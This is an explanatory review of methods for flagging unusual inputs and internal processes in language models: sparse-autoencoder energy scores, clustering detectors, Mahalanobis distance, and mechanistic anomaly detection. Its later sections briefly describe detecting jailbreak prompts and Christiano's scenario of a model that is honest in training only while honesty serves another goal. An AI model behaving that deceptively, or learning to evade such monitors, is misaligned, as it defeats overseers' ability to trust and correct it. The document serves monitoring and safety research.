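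To see what the penalty does, suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3f₁ + 4f₂, whose strengths add up to 7. It also equals 5f₃, so the penalty is lower when f₃ is used alone. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the strength of f₃ is 4.5. Lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 in squared error. Some reconstruction error is therefore normal even for familiar activations.

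### What changes when an activation is unfamiliar

The activations (4, 3) and (−5, 0) also have length 5. The first lies between f₁ and f₃, and its best description uses both. The second points away from all three features. Strengths can't be negative, so its best description has no active features, and the reconstruction error is the activation's squared length, 25.

Reconstruction error is the most direct novelty signal. It is high when an activation contains something that no combination of features can express.

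The number of active features, often written L₀, is another measure of novelty. Training rewards the SAE for using few features on common activations, so an activation that needs many is probably uncommon. In the typo experiment, L₀ rose as the text contained more misspellings. This signal requires an SAE trained with a penalty like the one above. A top-k SAE, a common alternative, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so its L₀ can't exceed k however unusual the input is.

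A detector can also count only the input's active features that were never active on the reference set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) calls this count the L0 distance. It works with top-k SAEs, because an unfamiliar input can change which k features are active. But it depends heavily on the size of the reference set. A feature that is active on one ordinary token in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 independent reference tokens. With tens of thousands of features in the dictionary, a small reference set could miss many ordinary ones.

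Weighting each active feature by its rarity avoids this sharp cutoff between seen and unseen features. A feature that was active on 1% of reference activations then adds to the score, and one that was active on 0.1% adds more.

Only the reconstruction error shows that (−5, 0) is novel. The point has no active features, so any count of features, weighted or not, gives it the lowest possible score and makes it look more ordinary than the familiar (3, 4).

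### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with rarity in what they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is 1 for a typical training activation and 3 for an activation with three times that error.

In the second term, pᵢ is the share of training activations on which feature i was active. The sum runs over all features, but inactive ones have zᵢ = 0 and add nothing. The logarithm is 0 for a feature active half the time, 2.2 for one active 10% of the time, and 6.9 for one active 0.1% of the time. It is negative for features active more than half the time, so these lower the score.

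The logarithm comes from the length of a description of which features are active. If features were independent, an efficient code would use a length of −log pᵢ to record that feature i is active and −log(1 − pᵢ) to record that it isn't. An active feature therefore makes the description longer by log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ] than an inactive one. If every active feature had a strength of 1, the second term would equal the length of the whole description, apart from a constant that is the same for every input.

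Consider an invented activation with a reconstruction error of 6, an SAE with s = 4, and three active features:

| Feature | Strength zᵢ | Share of training activations pᵢ | log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ] | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | −0.41 | −1.22 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| C | 1 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The reconstruction term is 6/4 = 1.5 and the features add 10.08, so F = 11.58. Feature C contributes the most although it is the weakest. If it were as common as B, it would add only 2.20 and F would be 6.88.

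Doubling B's strength would add another 4.39, nearly as much as C's rarity does. Suresh and colleagues introduce the second term to capture the number of active features, but it also depends on their strength, so a moderately common feature that is unusually strong can raise the score as much as a rare one. A feature that was never active in training has p = 0 and an infinite weight, so in practice p needs a lower limit.

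The balance between the terms is also unclear. Suresh and colleagues designed them to have similar scales, but they report a mean energy of about 528 for clean stories, even though a typical reconstruction term should be about 1. If the formula is taken literally, nearly all of that energy comes from the features. Alternatively, they may have measured s and the error it divides in different units, for example by averaging one over the activation's 512 numbers and summing the other.

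### Comparing strengths with the nearest cluster

An input can also be novel because it activates familiar features at unfamiliar strengths. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) found that in a transformer that classifies images, photographs from unfamiliar datasets activated the usual features of their predicted class, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of the class did. The paper therefore scores an image by how far the relative strengths of those features differ from the class's usual pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the angle between an image's z and the average z of its predicted class.

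A chatbot has no classes, so Chen and colleagues create groups by clustering. Their reference set contains about 206,000 safe examples, including maths problems, code, general instructions and refusals of harmful requests. For each one, they record the activation at the last token of the model's own response. Their simplest method, FREQMASK-KM, then works as follows:

1. Encode every reference activation with an SAE that has 16,384 features.
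2. Group the resulting lists of strengths into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points.
3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole reference set, and keep the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the mask.
4. Encode a new activation and find the nearest cluster centre, using all the features.
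5. Add up the absolute differences between the new strengths and the centre's, using only the features in the mask.

In an example with five features, a mask keeps the first three. Two clusters have centres at (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5, 0, 0). A new activation has feature strengths (1, 1, 1, 0, 3). Its squared distance is 19 from the first centre and 26 from the second, so the method compares it with the first. The score is |1 − 4| + |1 − 1| + |1 − 0| = 4. The fifth feature is rare and quite strong here, but it adds nothing to the score because the mask excludes it.

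This is almost the opposite of the energy score, which gives rare features the most weight. FREQMASK-KM can still work if unsafe responses mainly change the strengths of common features, as the unfamiliar photographs did. There is some evidence that they do. When Chen and colleagues clustered by which features were active and ignored their strengths, the AUROC for separating unsafe from safe examples fell from 0.937 to 0.860 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.914 to 0.785 on Ministral 8B. The change made almost no difference on two other models.

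### Local sparsity

Chen and colleagues explain the method's success by what they call local sparsity, which means that neighbouring activations mostly use the same features. A whole neighbourhood then involves only a small part of the dictionary, so a detector that compares an input with its neighbourhood would have far fewer features to deal with than the dictionary contains. Ordinary sparsity doesn't guarantee this, because it only limits how many features each activation uses, about 100 of the 16,384 in some of their SAEs. A neighbourhood of 100 such activations could still involve 10,000 different features.

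To test this, they measured effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance. For each cluster on Llama 3 8B, they kept the features most often active within it. The median effective dimension was 22. The medians for four other models ranged from 17.5 to 40.5.

The contrast between 22 and 16,384 overstates what clustering achieves. The effective dimension of the whole reference set, with all 16,384 features and no clusters, was only 72. Keeping only the features most frequent across the whole set reduced it to 51. The comparison also leaves out the original 4,096-dimensional activations, so it can't show whether the SAE made the data simpler.

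A more serious mismatch between this explanation and the method is that the figure of 22 comes from choosing separate features for each cluster, while FREQMASK-KM uses one mask for all of them. When Chen and colleagues used frequency to choose a separate mask for each cluster, the average AUROC over the five larger models fell from 0.904 to 0.790. A more elaborate method, which trains a mask for each cluster and scores by reconstruction error, reached 0.909. Separate masks can therefore work, but a low effective dimension doesn't guarantee a good detector.

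Removing the mask entirely had uneven effects. Chen and colleagues gave the unmasked version its own best number of clusters and compared it with the normal method:

| Model | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.776 | 0.762 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.781 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.766 | 0.856 |

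They conclude that masks matter more for larger models. That may be right, but the evidence comes from only two models, and those two also differ from the others in other ways: their SAEs were trained with a different penalty, and their masks are smaller (50 and 25 features, compared with 100 to 400).

The size of the mask can matter more than whether one is used. With 100 clusters, increasing the mask from 50 features to 200 raised the AUROC on Qwen3 from 0.378, which is worse than guessing, to 0.915, but lowered it on Gemma from 0.820 to 0.549. Chen and colleagues chose the mask size and the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, as does choosing the best layer.

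### Do these scores add anything to a distance?

Several of these papers also tested Mahalanobis distance on the original activations. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Test | SAE score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt stories, typos in 20% of words (Suresh and colleagues) | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Misspelt stories, typos in 80% of words (Suresh and colleagues) | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Answers from a faulty rule, Llama 3.1 8B (Johnston and colleagues) | 0.737 | 0.741 |
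| Unsafe responses, mean of five models (Chen and colleagues) | 0.904 | 0.893 |
| Unfamiliar images, vision transformer (Karmacharya and colleagues) | 0.924 | 0.894 |

The SAE scores are slightly better overall, but part of the improvement may not come from the SAEs. For example, the image detector of Karmacharya and colleagues combined several layers, and adding layers also improved a nearest-neighbour score that used no SAE. The average for unsafe responses also combines opposite results, since FREQMASK-KM did better than Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3 (0.937 against 0.913) but worse on Gemma (0.856 against 0.901).

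Two scores can have similar averages and still flag different inputs. Using both could then catch more, but if they flag the same inputs, the SAE is mostly a compute-heavy way to calculate a distance. Two findings on this seem to conflict. Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between an SAE detector and a Mahalanobis detector, while Suresh and colleagues report correlations below 0.09 in absolute value between the energy score and two other scores, including Mahalanobis distance.

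The two papers correlated different quantities. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. For each combination of dataset and layer, they fitted each detector on correct answers and calculated its AUROC for picking out faulty ones. Their correlation between the AUROCs of the SAE and Mahalanobis detectors shows that the two did well on the same datasets and layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, detectors typically did very well on arithmetic and close to chance on most other subjects, which by itself would make the AUROCs of two activation-based detectors correlate.

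Detectors can have identical AUROCs and still disagree about individual inputs. Suppose one detector gives two unusual inputs scores of 4 and 2, and two ordinary inputs 3 and 1. Another gives the same unusual inputs 2 and 4, and the ordinary ones 1 and 3. Each detector has an AUROC of 0.75, but their scores have a correlation of −0.6. Adding the scores gives 6 for both unusual inputs and 4 for both ordinary ones, which separates them perfectly. A correlation of 0.99 between AUROCs therefore doesn't show that one of the detectors is redundant.

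Suresh and colleagues compared scores input by input, but on an easier kind of novelty (typos) and in a very small model. The correlation between energy and Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 with typos in 20% of words and 0.66 with typos in 80%, so the figure "below 0.09" applies only to the milder shift.

Some of that increase probably arises because both scores separate misspelt stories from clean ones well. When both are much higher for misspelt stories, they are correlated across the pooled stories even if they are uncorrelated within each group. For Gaussian scores with the AUROCs in the table and equal numbers of clean and misspelt stories, this effect alone would give a correlation of about 0.75. The 0.66 is therefore weak evidence that the two scores rank stories similarly within each group.

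A low correlation doesn't prove that the energy score adds useful information either, since random noise would also be uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance. The energy score's AUROC of 0.815 shows that it isn't noise, so combining the two might well help in this model. The better test is to combine them and see whether the AUROC rises on new inputs. Johnston and colleagues combined a different pair: activations and estimates of how much each part of the model affected the answer. The AUROCs of detectors based on these two sources had a correlation of only 0.60, yet a simple combination brought no improvement.

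### What the scores depend on

An SAE's own training data act as a second reference set. Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on a million chatbot conversations. If s and the shares pᵢ also come from these conversations, as the energy score's definition requires, a high energy means that an activation is unusual for a chat. A legal contract could score high because chats seldom contain one, even if Llama's pretraining data included thousands of contracts.

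The SAE also has to suit the version of the model it monitors. Johnston and colleagues trained their SAEs on the original model and applied them to fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the dictionary had no feature for it, so it could only appear as a misleading mixture of old features or as reconstruction error, which the L0 distance ignores.

Unexplained error is a problem even without fine-tuning. Suresh and colleagues state that their approach assumes an SAE that accounts for most of the variance in the activations. With a poor SAE, the error on ordinary inputs is already large and variable, so an unusual input has to add a lot of error to stand out. FREQMASK-KM uses only the encoder and never computes this error, so its score stays the same if an unusual input changes an activation only in ways the encoder does not pick up.

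Finally, two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings, but from different random starting weights, learn different features. Suresh and colleagues argue that the features as a whole still cover much the same space, and that a score which adds up many of them should be stable. They retrained the SAEs for their small model from three random starting points and got nearly identical energy results each time, though they tested this only on typos. An explanation that names the features behind a flag may be less stable than the total score, because another training run might have divided the same activation differently. This variation between runs also makes separately trained SAEs a poor tool for comparing two models, which is one reason to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

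## What does a high score say about an unfamiliar input?

An input can get a high novelty score for quite different reasons. Suppose a detector's reference set consists of tidy general-knowledge questions, and a small language model receives these four prompts:

| Prompt | What is unfamiliar | Is the answer likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Waht is the captial of Frnace?" | The surface form | Probably not |
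| A well-written question about Roman drainage law | The topic | It depends on the training data |
| "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" (he doesn't exist) | The person, about whom the model has no facts | Yes, unless the model declines to answer |
| "What is 48,173 × 92,637?" | Very little | Yes, without a calculator |

People read a flag as a sign of odd surface form, an unfamiliar topic, missing knowledge or a likely error. These often occur together, but the prompts show that they don't have to. A typical detector would probably score the first two prompts highest and might not flag the last.

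### Typos in a model trained without them

The cleanest evidence on surface form comes from the typo experiment of Suresh and colleagues, whose small model had seen essentially no misspelt words. They made one change to each of a chosen share of the words in each story, either swapping two neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key or getting the capitals wrong. They then counted the different SAE features active anywhere in the story at layer 6 of 8.

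The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on the clean text, averaged over 50 stories and 50 random sets of typos.

Suresh and colleagues call most of the extra features spurious because the clean text doesn't activate them. But a count alone can't show that the features are spurious, since the model might, for instance, process a misspelt word much as it would a new character's name, which would be a sensible use of existing features.

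The mean energy score, which combines reconstruction error with the rarity of the active features, also rose, from 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Nothing else about the stories changed, so the typos must have caused the increase.

But the average is a poor guide to any one story. When 20% of words had typos, the AUROC was 0.815, so a random misspelt story scored lower than a random clean one almost a fifth of the time. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with the same spread, the misspelt stories averaged about 1.3 standard deviations higher, and a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only about 35% of them.

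A batch is much easier to judge than a single story, because the average score of 25 independent stories varies only a fifth as much as a single score. The same shift would be more than six standard deviations of that average. With typos in 80% of words, even single stories were easy to classify, and a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean flagged 99.8% of misspelt stories and about 2% of clean ones.

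Even a score that reliably detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't show how they are unfamiliar. Correctly spelt passages of Shakespeare had a mean energy of 600.4, higher than that of stories with half their words misspelt. More recent poetry had a mean of 558.0. A story with a moderate number of typos can therefore get the same score as a correctly spelt poem.

What counts as novel also depends on the model. Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, where typos in 80% of words raised the mean energy of the stories from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

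Some evidence suggests that differences in score between individual misspelt stories are meaningful. Suresh and colleagues sorted stories with the same typo rate by energy, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a copy of the small model on each. They then tested how well each copy predicted new misspelt text. At layer 6, training on stories above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom tenth. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance improved the loss by at most about 2%. On average, then, high-energy stories were more useful for training the small model. The same procedure brought only minimal gains for Llama.

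### Do unusual activations go with worse answers?

Suresh and colleagues tested whether typos also harm performance by adding them to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Two OpenAI models lost less. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

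As the typo rate rose, Llama had more active features and gave worse answers, so novelty and errors increased together on average. These averages don't show whether novelty predicts errors on individual questions. Typos could raise the feature count on every question but cause errors on only some of them, for reasons unrelated to the count. To predict errors from novelty, we would need to know whether, at the same typo rate, the questions with the most extra features are the ones the model gets wrong.

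Scores also don't fall in proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when the typo rate rose from 0 to 5%, and only 6 more when it rose from 5% to 75%. On MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions models have seen in training, typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's score by 7.4 points. This is less than half the drop caused by typos in 5% of words on the original exam.

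Memorisation may explain part of this difference. If many of the original questions were in Llama's training data, a typo could disrupt its recall of a memorised answer. Suresh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU-CF result that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. That seems right, but memorisation could still account for much of the original drop.

A stronger test of whether unusual activations cause errors is to make them less unusual and see whether the answers improve. Suresh and colleagues tried this on a reading test whose passages contained speech recognition errors. They trained a small set of added weights in Llama to move the SAE features for these noisy passages towards the average for clean passages. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

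| Model | Noisy passages | Clean passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 49.45% | 59.97% | 10.52 points |
| After training | 58.33% | 67.88% | 9.55 points |

Accuracy on noisy passages rose almost to the original level for clean passages, but accuracy on clean passages rose by nearly as much, so the gap between the two hardly shrank. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than removing the effect of the noise.

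Their work on jailbreaks has a similar problem. Among about 9,900 jailbreak prompts, the ones that succeeded activated more features at the last token than the ones Llama refused. A one-class SVM that used only a count of extra features classified about two thirds of both groups correctly, so the count is a modest signal for any single prompt. They then trained Llama to give the successful prompts the average features of the refused ones, and the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. This training is a useful defence, but it doesn't show that novelty made the jailbreaks work, because moving any prompt's activations towards those of refused prompts would probably make a refusal more likely.

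### Novelty, perplexity and the quality of a text

In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether novelty predicts quality. They used a model trained on summarising BBC articles to summarise texts from four sources. For each source, three people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 5, and the median rating served as the measure of a summary's quality. Ren and colleagues tested whether relative Mahalanobis distance predicted these ratings better than the summary's perplexity under the same model.

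They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.256 means the rankings agree on 63% of pairs. In the table, a positive value means a lower perplexity or distance went with a better summary.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four sources |
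|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Novelty of the input text | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Novelty of the summary | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and novelty of the summary | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

On BBC articles, perplexity predicted quality much better than either novelty score. When the four sources were mixed, both novelty scores did better than perplexity, and combining perplexity with the novelty of the summary did better still.

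The novelty of the input text does well on the mixture mainly because it separates the sources. The average rating was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. A score that recognises chat dialogues will therefore predict poor summaries, even if it can't tell a good summary of a dialogue from a bad one. Within each source, its correlation with quality was close to zero, or small enough to be chance. (With 100 summaries, values up to about 0.13 could easily arise by chance.)

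The novelty of the summary is more informative. Within the chat dialogues, its τ was 0.314, compared with 0.068 for perplexity. The activations can reveal a garbled or irrelevant summary even when the model assigned each word a high probability. This suggests scoring the output as well as the input when deciding whether to trust a generated text.

Ren and colleagues explain why perplexity and distance scores complement each other. Perplexity rises with ambiguity, while distance rises when the training data has few similar examples. A sentence with five equally good translations can have a high perplexity even if the model has seen thousands like it. An unfamiliar text can have a low perplexity if the model is confidently wrong.

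The advantage of novelty over perplexity didn't extend to translation. Across ten test sets, perplexity correlated better with an automatic measure of translation quality (τ = 0.286) than the novelty of the input did (τ = 0.195). Combining the two raised τ to 0.361.

The results on individual test sets show why novelty did worse. The AUROC in the table measures how well relative distance separates each set from familiar text, and quality runs from 0 to 1.

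| Text | AUROC of novelty | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text held out from training | – | 0.674 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| The Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

How unfamiliar a text is relates only partly to how hard it is to translate. The 2014 news was clearly distinguishable from the familiar text, yet the model translated it better. The medical texts were slightly more novel, and the model translated them slightly worse. The Koran was the only case where high novelty accompanied a large fall in translation quality.

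### Using correct answers as the reference set

We could instead change the reference set so that distance from it better tracks what we care about. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for answers from general language models by choosing the reference tokens with a correctness criterion. At each layer, the method computes a Mahalanobis distance for each generated token and averages these over the answer. Another version uses relative Mahalanobis distance, with tokens generated from a separate set of prompts as the background.

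If the reference set contains only tokens from the model's correct answers, a high score means roughly "unlike those tokens", which is closer to a prediction of error. But someone must first decide which answers are correct, so the method relies partly on labels, which a novelty detector otherwise doesn't need. Topic can still affect the score, because a correct medical answer may be far from all the reference answers if they are about geography.

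Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, used true statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" as the reference and looked for false ones such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". Their method searches for a group of sentences and a group of individual activation numbers that are unusual together:

1. For each number in a sentence's activation, find its rank among the values for the reference sentences. Convert the rank to a p-value, the share of reference values at least as extreme.
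2. If a group contains only ordinary sentences, about 5% of its p-values should be below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on.
3. Search for the group with the largest excess of small p-values, relative to the variation expected by chance.

If a group has 100 p-values, we expect 5 to be below 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Finding 20 would put the group almost 7 standard deviations above expectation.

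The test sets had 800 sentences, of which 80 were false. On BERT, the method did no better than chance, since 7 to 11% of the sentences it flagged were false. On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the best version flagged about 107 sentences at layer 20, and 48 of them were false. At layer 24, 69% of the flagged sentences were false, but this figure varied widely between test sets, and the method flagged only 42% of the false sentences.

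For comparison, a supervised classifier trained on true and false statements about other topics caught 74% of the false sentences at layer 20, and 33% of the sentences it flagged were false. So a reference set of true statements can compete with labelled examples when the topic changes. But the method might be detecting unusual pairings of words rather than falsehood, since "Surrey" and "Kenya" seldom occur together. Testing a true statement about an obscure town would help to distinguish these explanations. The models also only read the sentences, and a model that writes a false sentence itself might have different activations.

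### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

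They then looked at SAE features at the last token of each name. For each feature, they computed the share of known names on which it was active minus the same share for unknown names. They took each feature's lowest difference across the four types of name, so that a feature had to work for all of them, and selected the feature for which this was highest. They selected an "unknown" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

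The "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James". The "unknown" feature is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on "Michael Joordan", which is a known name with one extra letter. This might explain why a few typos can lower exam scores so much. A typo in the one name that a question depends on could prevent the model from recalling the answer, while a typo in "the" may hardly matter, even though the total novelty of the question might be similar in both cases.

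To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations directly:

x_new = x + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. With the same direction added, it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect overall, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it couldn't discuss.

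These changes are drastic, since α was about twice the normal length of the whole activation. In a gentler test, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

They also found that the "unknown" direction works partly through some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention), which normally collect facts from the name and carry them to the end of the prompt. Adding the direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

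This makes a novelty score hard to interpret as a measure of missing knowledge. Text is full of obscure names, so a model processing another one may be in a familiar internal state, and the SAE even has a feature for that state. The energy score doesn't help much either. Ferrando and colleagues considered only features active on at most 2% of random tokens, so if the SAE's training data are similar, both the "known" and the "unknown" feature have a weight of at least 3.9 in the energy formula. A known name like Michael Jordan could therefore raise the score as much as an unknown one like Wilson Brown.

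Missing knowledge also differs from a likely error, since a model may recall many facts about a film but not the one asked about. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predicted wrong answers, leaving out questions that the model declined. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, the best feature, measured before the model started to answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. It was most active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. They needed answers labelled right or wrong to find this feature, so it is closer to a linear probe than to a novelty detector.

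### Finding what raised a score

When an input gets a high score, we can often work out which parts contributed most. Ren and colleagues did this for sentences by removing them one at a time:

contribution of a sentence = score of the whole text − score without that sentence

The one example given is a news article scraped from the web along with some tweets containing emojis. The tweets had positive contributions and the main text had negative ones, which is a sensible result, but we can't tell from one example how often the method works. It may fail when much of the text is odd. If half of an article's 40 sentences are tweets, removing one will barely change the average activation, so each tweet will seem unimportant.

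We can also split the score by direction, because squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of one term per direction. The largest terms indicate where the input departs most from the reference set, but with thousands of directions, some terms will be large by chance. For an ordinary Gaussian input in 4,096 dimensions, the average term is 1, but the largest is typically around 14. A term of 14 therefore doesn't explain a high score, and the direction it corresponds to seldom has an obvious meaning.

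SAE features are easier to interpret because we can look at the inputs that activate them most. Karmacharya and colleagues automated this for image classifiers. For each feature, they collected the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and used a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, to describe what the images had in common. Each flagged input then comes with a list of concepts, such as a texture or a type of animal.

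The concepts also matched familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, whether the unfamiliar images showed new subjects or were corrupted versions of familiar ones. This is evidence about how classifiers process unfamiliar images, but it also means that flags are hard to explain. The labels come from familiar images, and they fit worst on the inputs that a detector is supposed to flag. An unfamiliar animal might activate a feature labelled "dog fur", and the explanation would then describe the wrong animal. The reconstruction error is even harder to explain, because by definition no feature accounts for it.

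Rateike and colleagues' method returns the flagged sentences and a list of the individual activations that were unusual on them. They suggest that developers could use this list to decide which parts of a model to retrain, but an unusual activation may not affect the model's output. Testing whether it does requires changing it and comparing the effect with that of changing randomly chosen activations. Ferrando and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for their "known" and "unknown" features, but they had found those features using labelled names, and a novelty flag doesn't come with such labels.

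### Telling the four readings apart

Each explanation for a flag suggests a different test. To check whether surface form caused it, we can correct the input's spelling and formatting without changing the meaning, then score it again. If the score falls to an ordinary level, the form caused the flag. The typo experiment did the reverse by adding typos to clean stories.

If a question about Roman drainage law scored high only because its topic was new, it should score much lower after we add ordinary texts on that subject to the reference set and refit the detector. The layer at which an input looks unusual might be a quicker clue to whether only the topic is new. In the image classifiers of Karmacharya and colleagues, corrupted photographs stood out most at earlier layers, while some sets of unfamiliar objects stood out most at the last one. But photographs of textures, which also counted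 as new subject matter, stood out at earlier layers too, so the clue isn't dependable, and we don't know whether it applies to text.

To test whether a high score indicates missing knowledge, we need questions whose answers we already know. Ferrando and colleagues used several facts per name, which is better than one because a model can guess a single fact correctly. Testing whether a high score indicates a likely error requires checking the model's answers on similar inputs. Ideally, the test compares high and low scores within the same topic, since a difference between topics can make a detector look better at predicting errors than it is.

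An input can pass several of these tests at once. Correcting "Michael Joordan" to "Michael Jordan" would probably lower the novelty score and let the model recall his date of birth. In that case, the odd surface form caused the missing knowledge, which would have caused the error.

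## Can a novelty score show that a model is working differently inside?

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag inputs on which a model reaches its output by a different internal process than it uses on trusted inputs, whether or not the inputs themselves look strange. For example, a model can process a misspelt question in its usual way, or reach an ordinary answer by an unusual process.

### The normal reason for an output

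In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed testing whether a model's output has its usual internal explanation, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every trusted example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is still there. In a new input, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. The model predicts the same picture, so nobody can detect the theft from the output. Christiano would find the normal explanation for the picture on the trusted examples, then test whether it still holds on the new input.

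Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond. On trusted inputs, f varies around an average. For a new input, we want to know how much of f(x)'s deviation from that average comes from the usual causes.

Suppose an output f = a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two internal processes. On trusted inputs, a varies around 2 and b is always 0. One new input has a = 5 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 5. Both give an output of 5, which is 3 above average. For the first input, a explains the whole deviation, while for the second, a lowers the output by 2 relative to the average and b raises it by 5.

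A distance score would flag the second input too, because b never varied in the reference set, so novelty detectors are a reasonable first attempt at the problem. But a new topic or a typo can change the activations along thousands of other directions without changing why the model gave its answer. And if b is often active on trusted inputs for some unrelated purpose, its activity on the new input will look normal. According to the Alignment Research Center's post, a model can behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. So "the model is working differently" is a stronger claim than "the input is unusual", and it needs evidence about what caused the output.

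The post also gives examples from language models, such as a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. This might happen because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, or because it has the information but predicts that the character wouldn't. The most ambitious application is to a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, and stops when it no longer does. Christiano hopes that the two kinds of answer would have different explanations even if they involve the same parts of the model.

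The main obstacle is that nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation". The post acknowledges this and adds that finding explanations for a real model's behaviour may be impossible. Experiments have therefore tested simpler substitutes, starting with the distance scores described earlier.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tested those scores directly in experiments with named characters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the older Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about twelve subjects, with correct answers for Alice and answers that followed a faulty rule for Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind the fine-tuned models, explains that Bob consistently uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer. Alice and Bob often give the same answer for different reasons, which makes the set-up a fair version of the diamond problem.

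Johnston and colleagues fitted each detector only on Alice's easy questions, those below the 25th percentile of difficulty. They then tested whether it could tell Bob's questions from Alice's among the hard ones, those above the 75th percentile. This setup resembles the situation of a supervisor who can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob, so a detector fitted on Alice's prompts could succeed just by detecting the different name. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. They fitted the detectors on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on prompts with twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral, the extra names improved the accuracy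 of Mahalanobis distance only on modular addition. On the other tasks, its accuracy stayed the same or fell, often by a lot. Part of the earlier success had therefore come from the difference in names.

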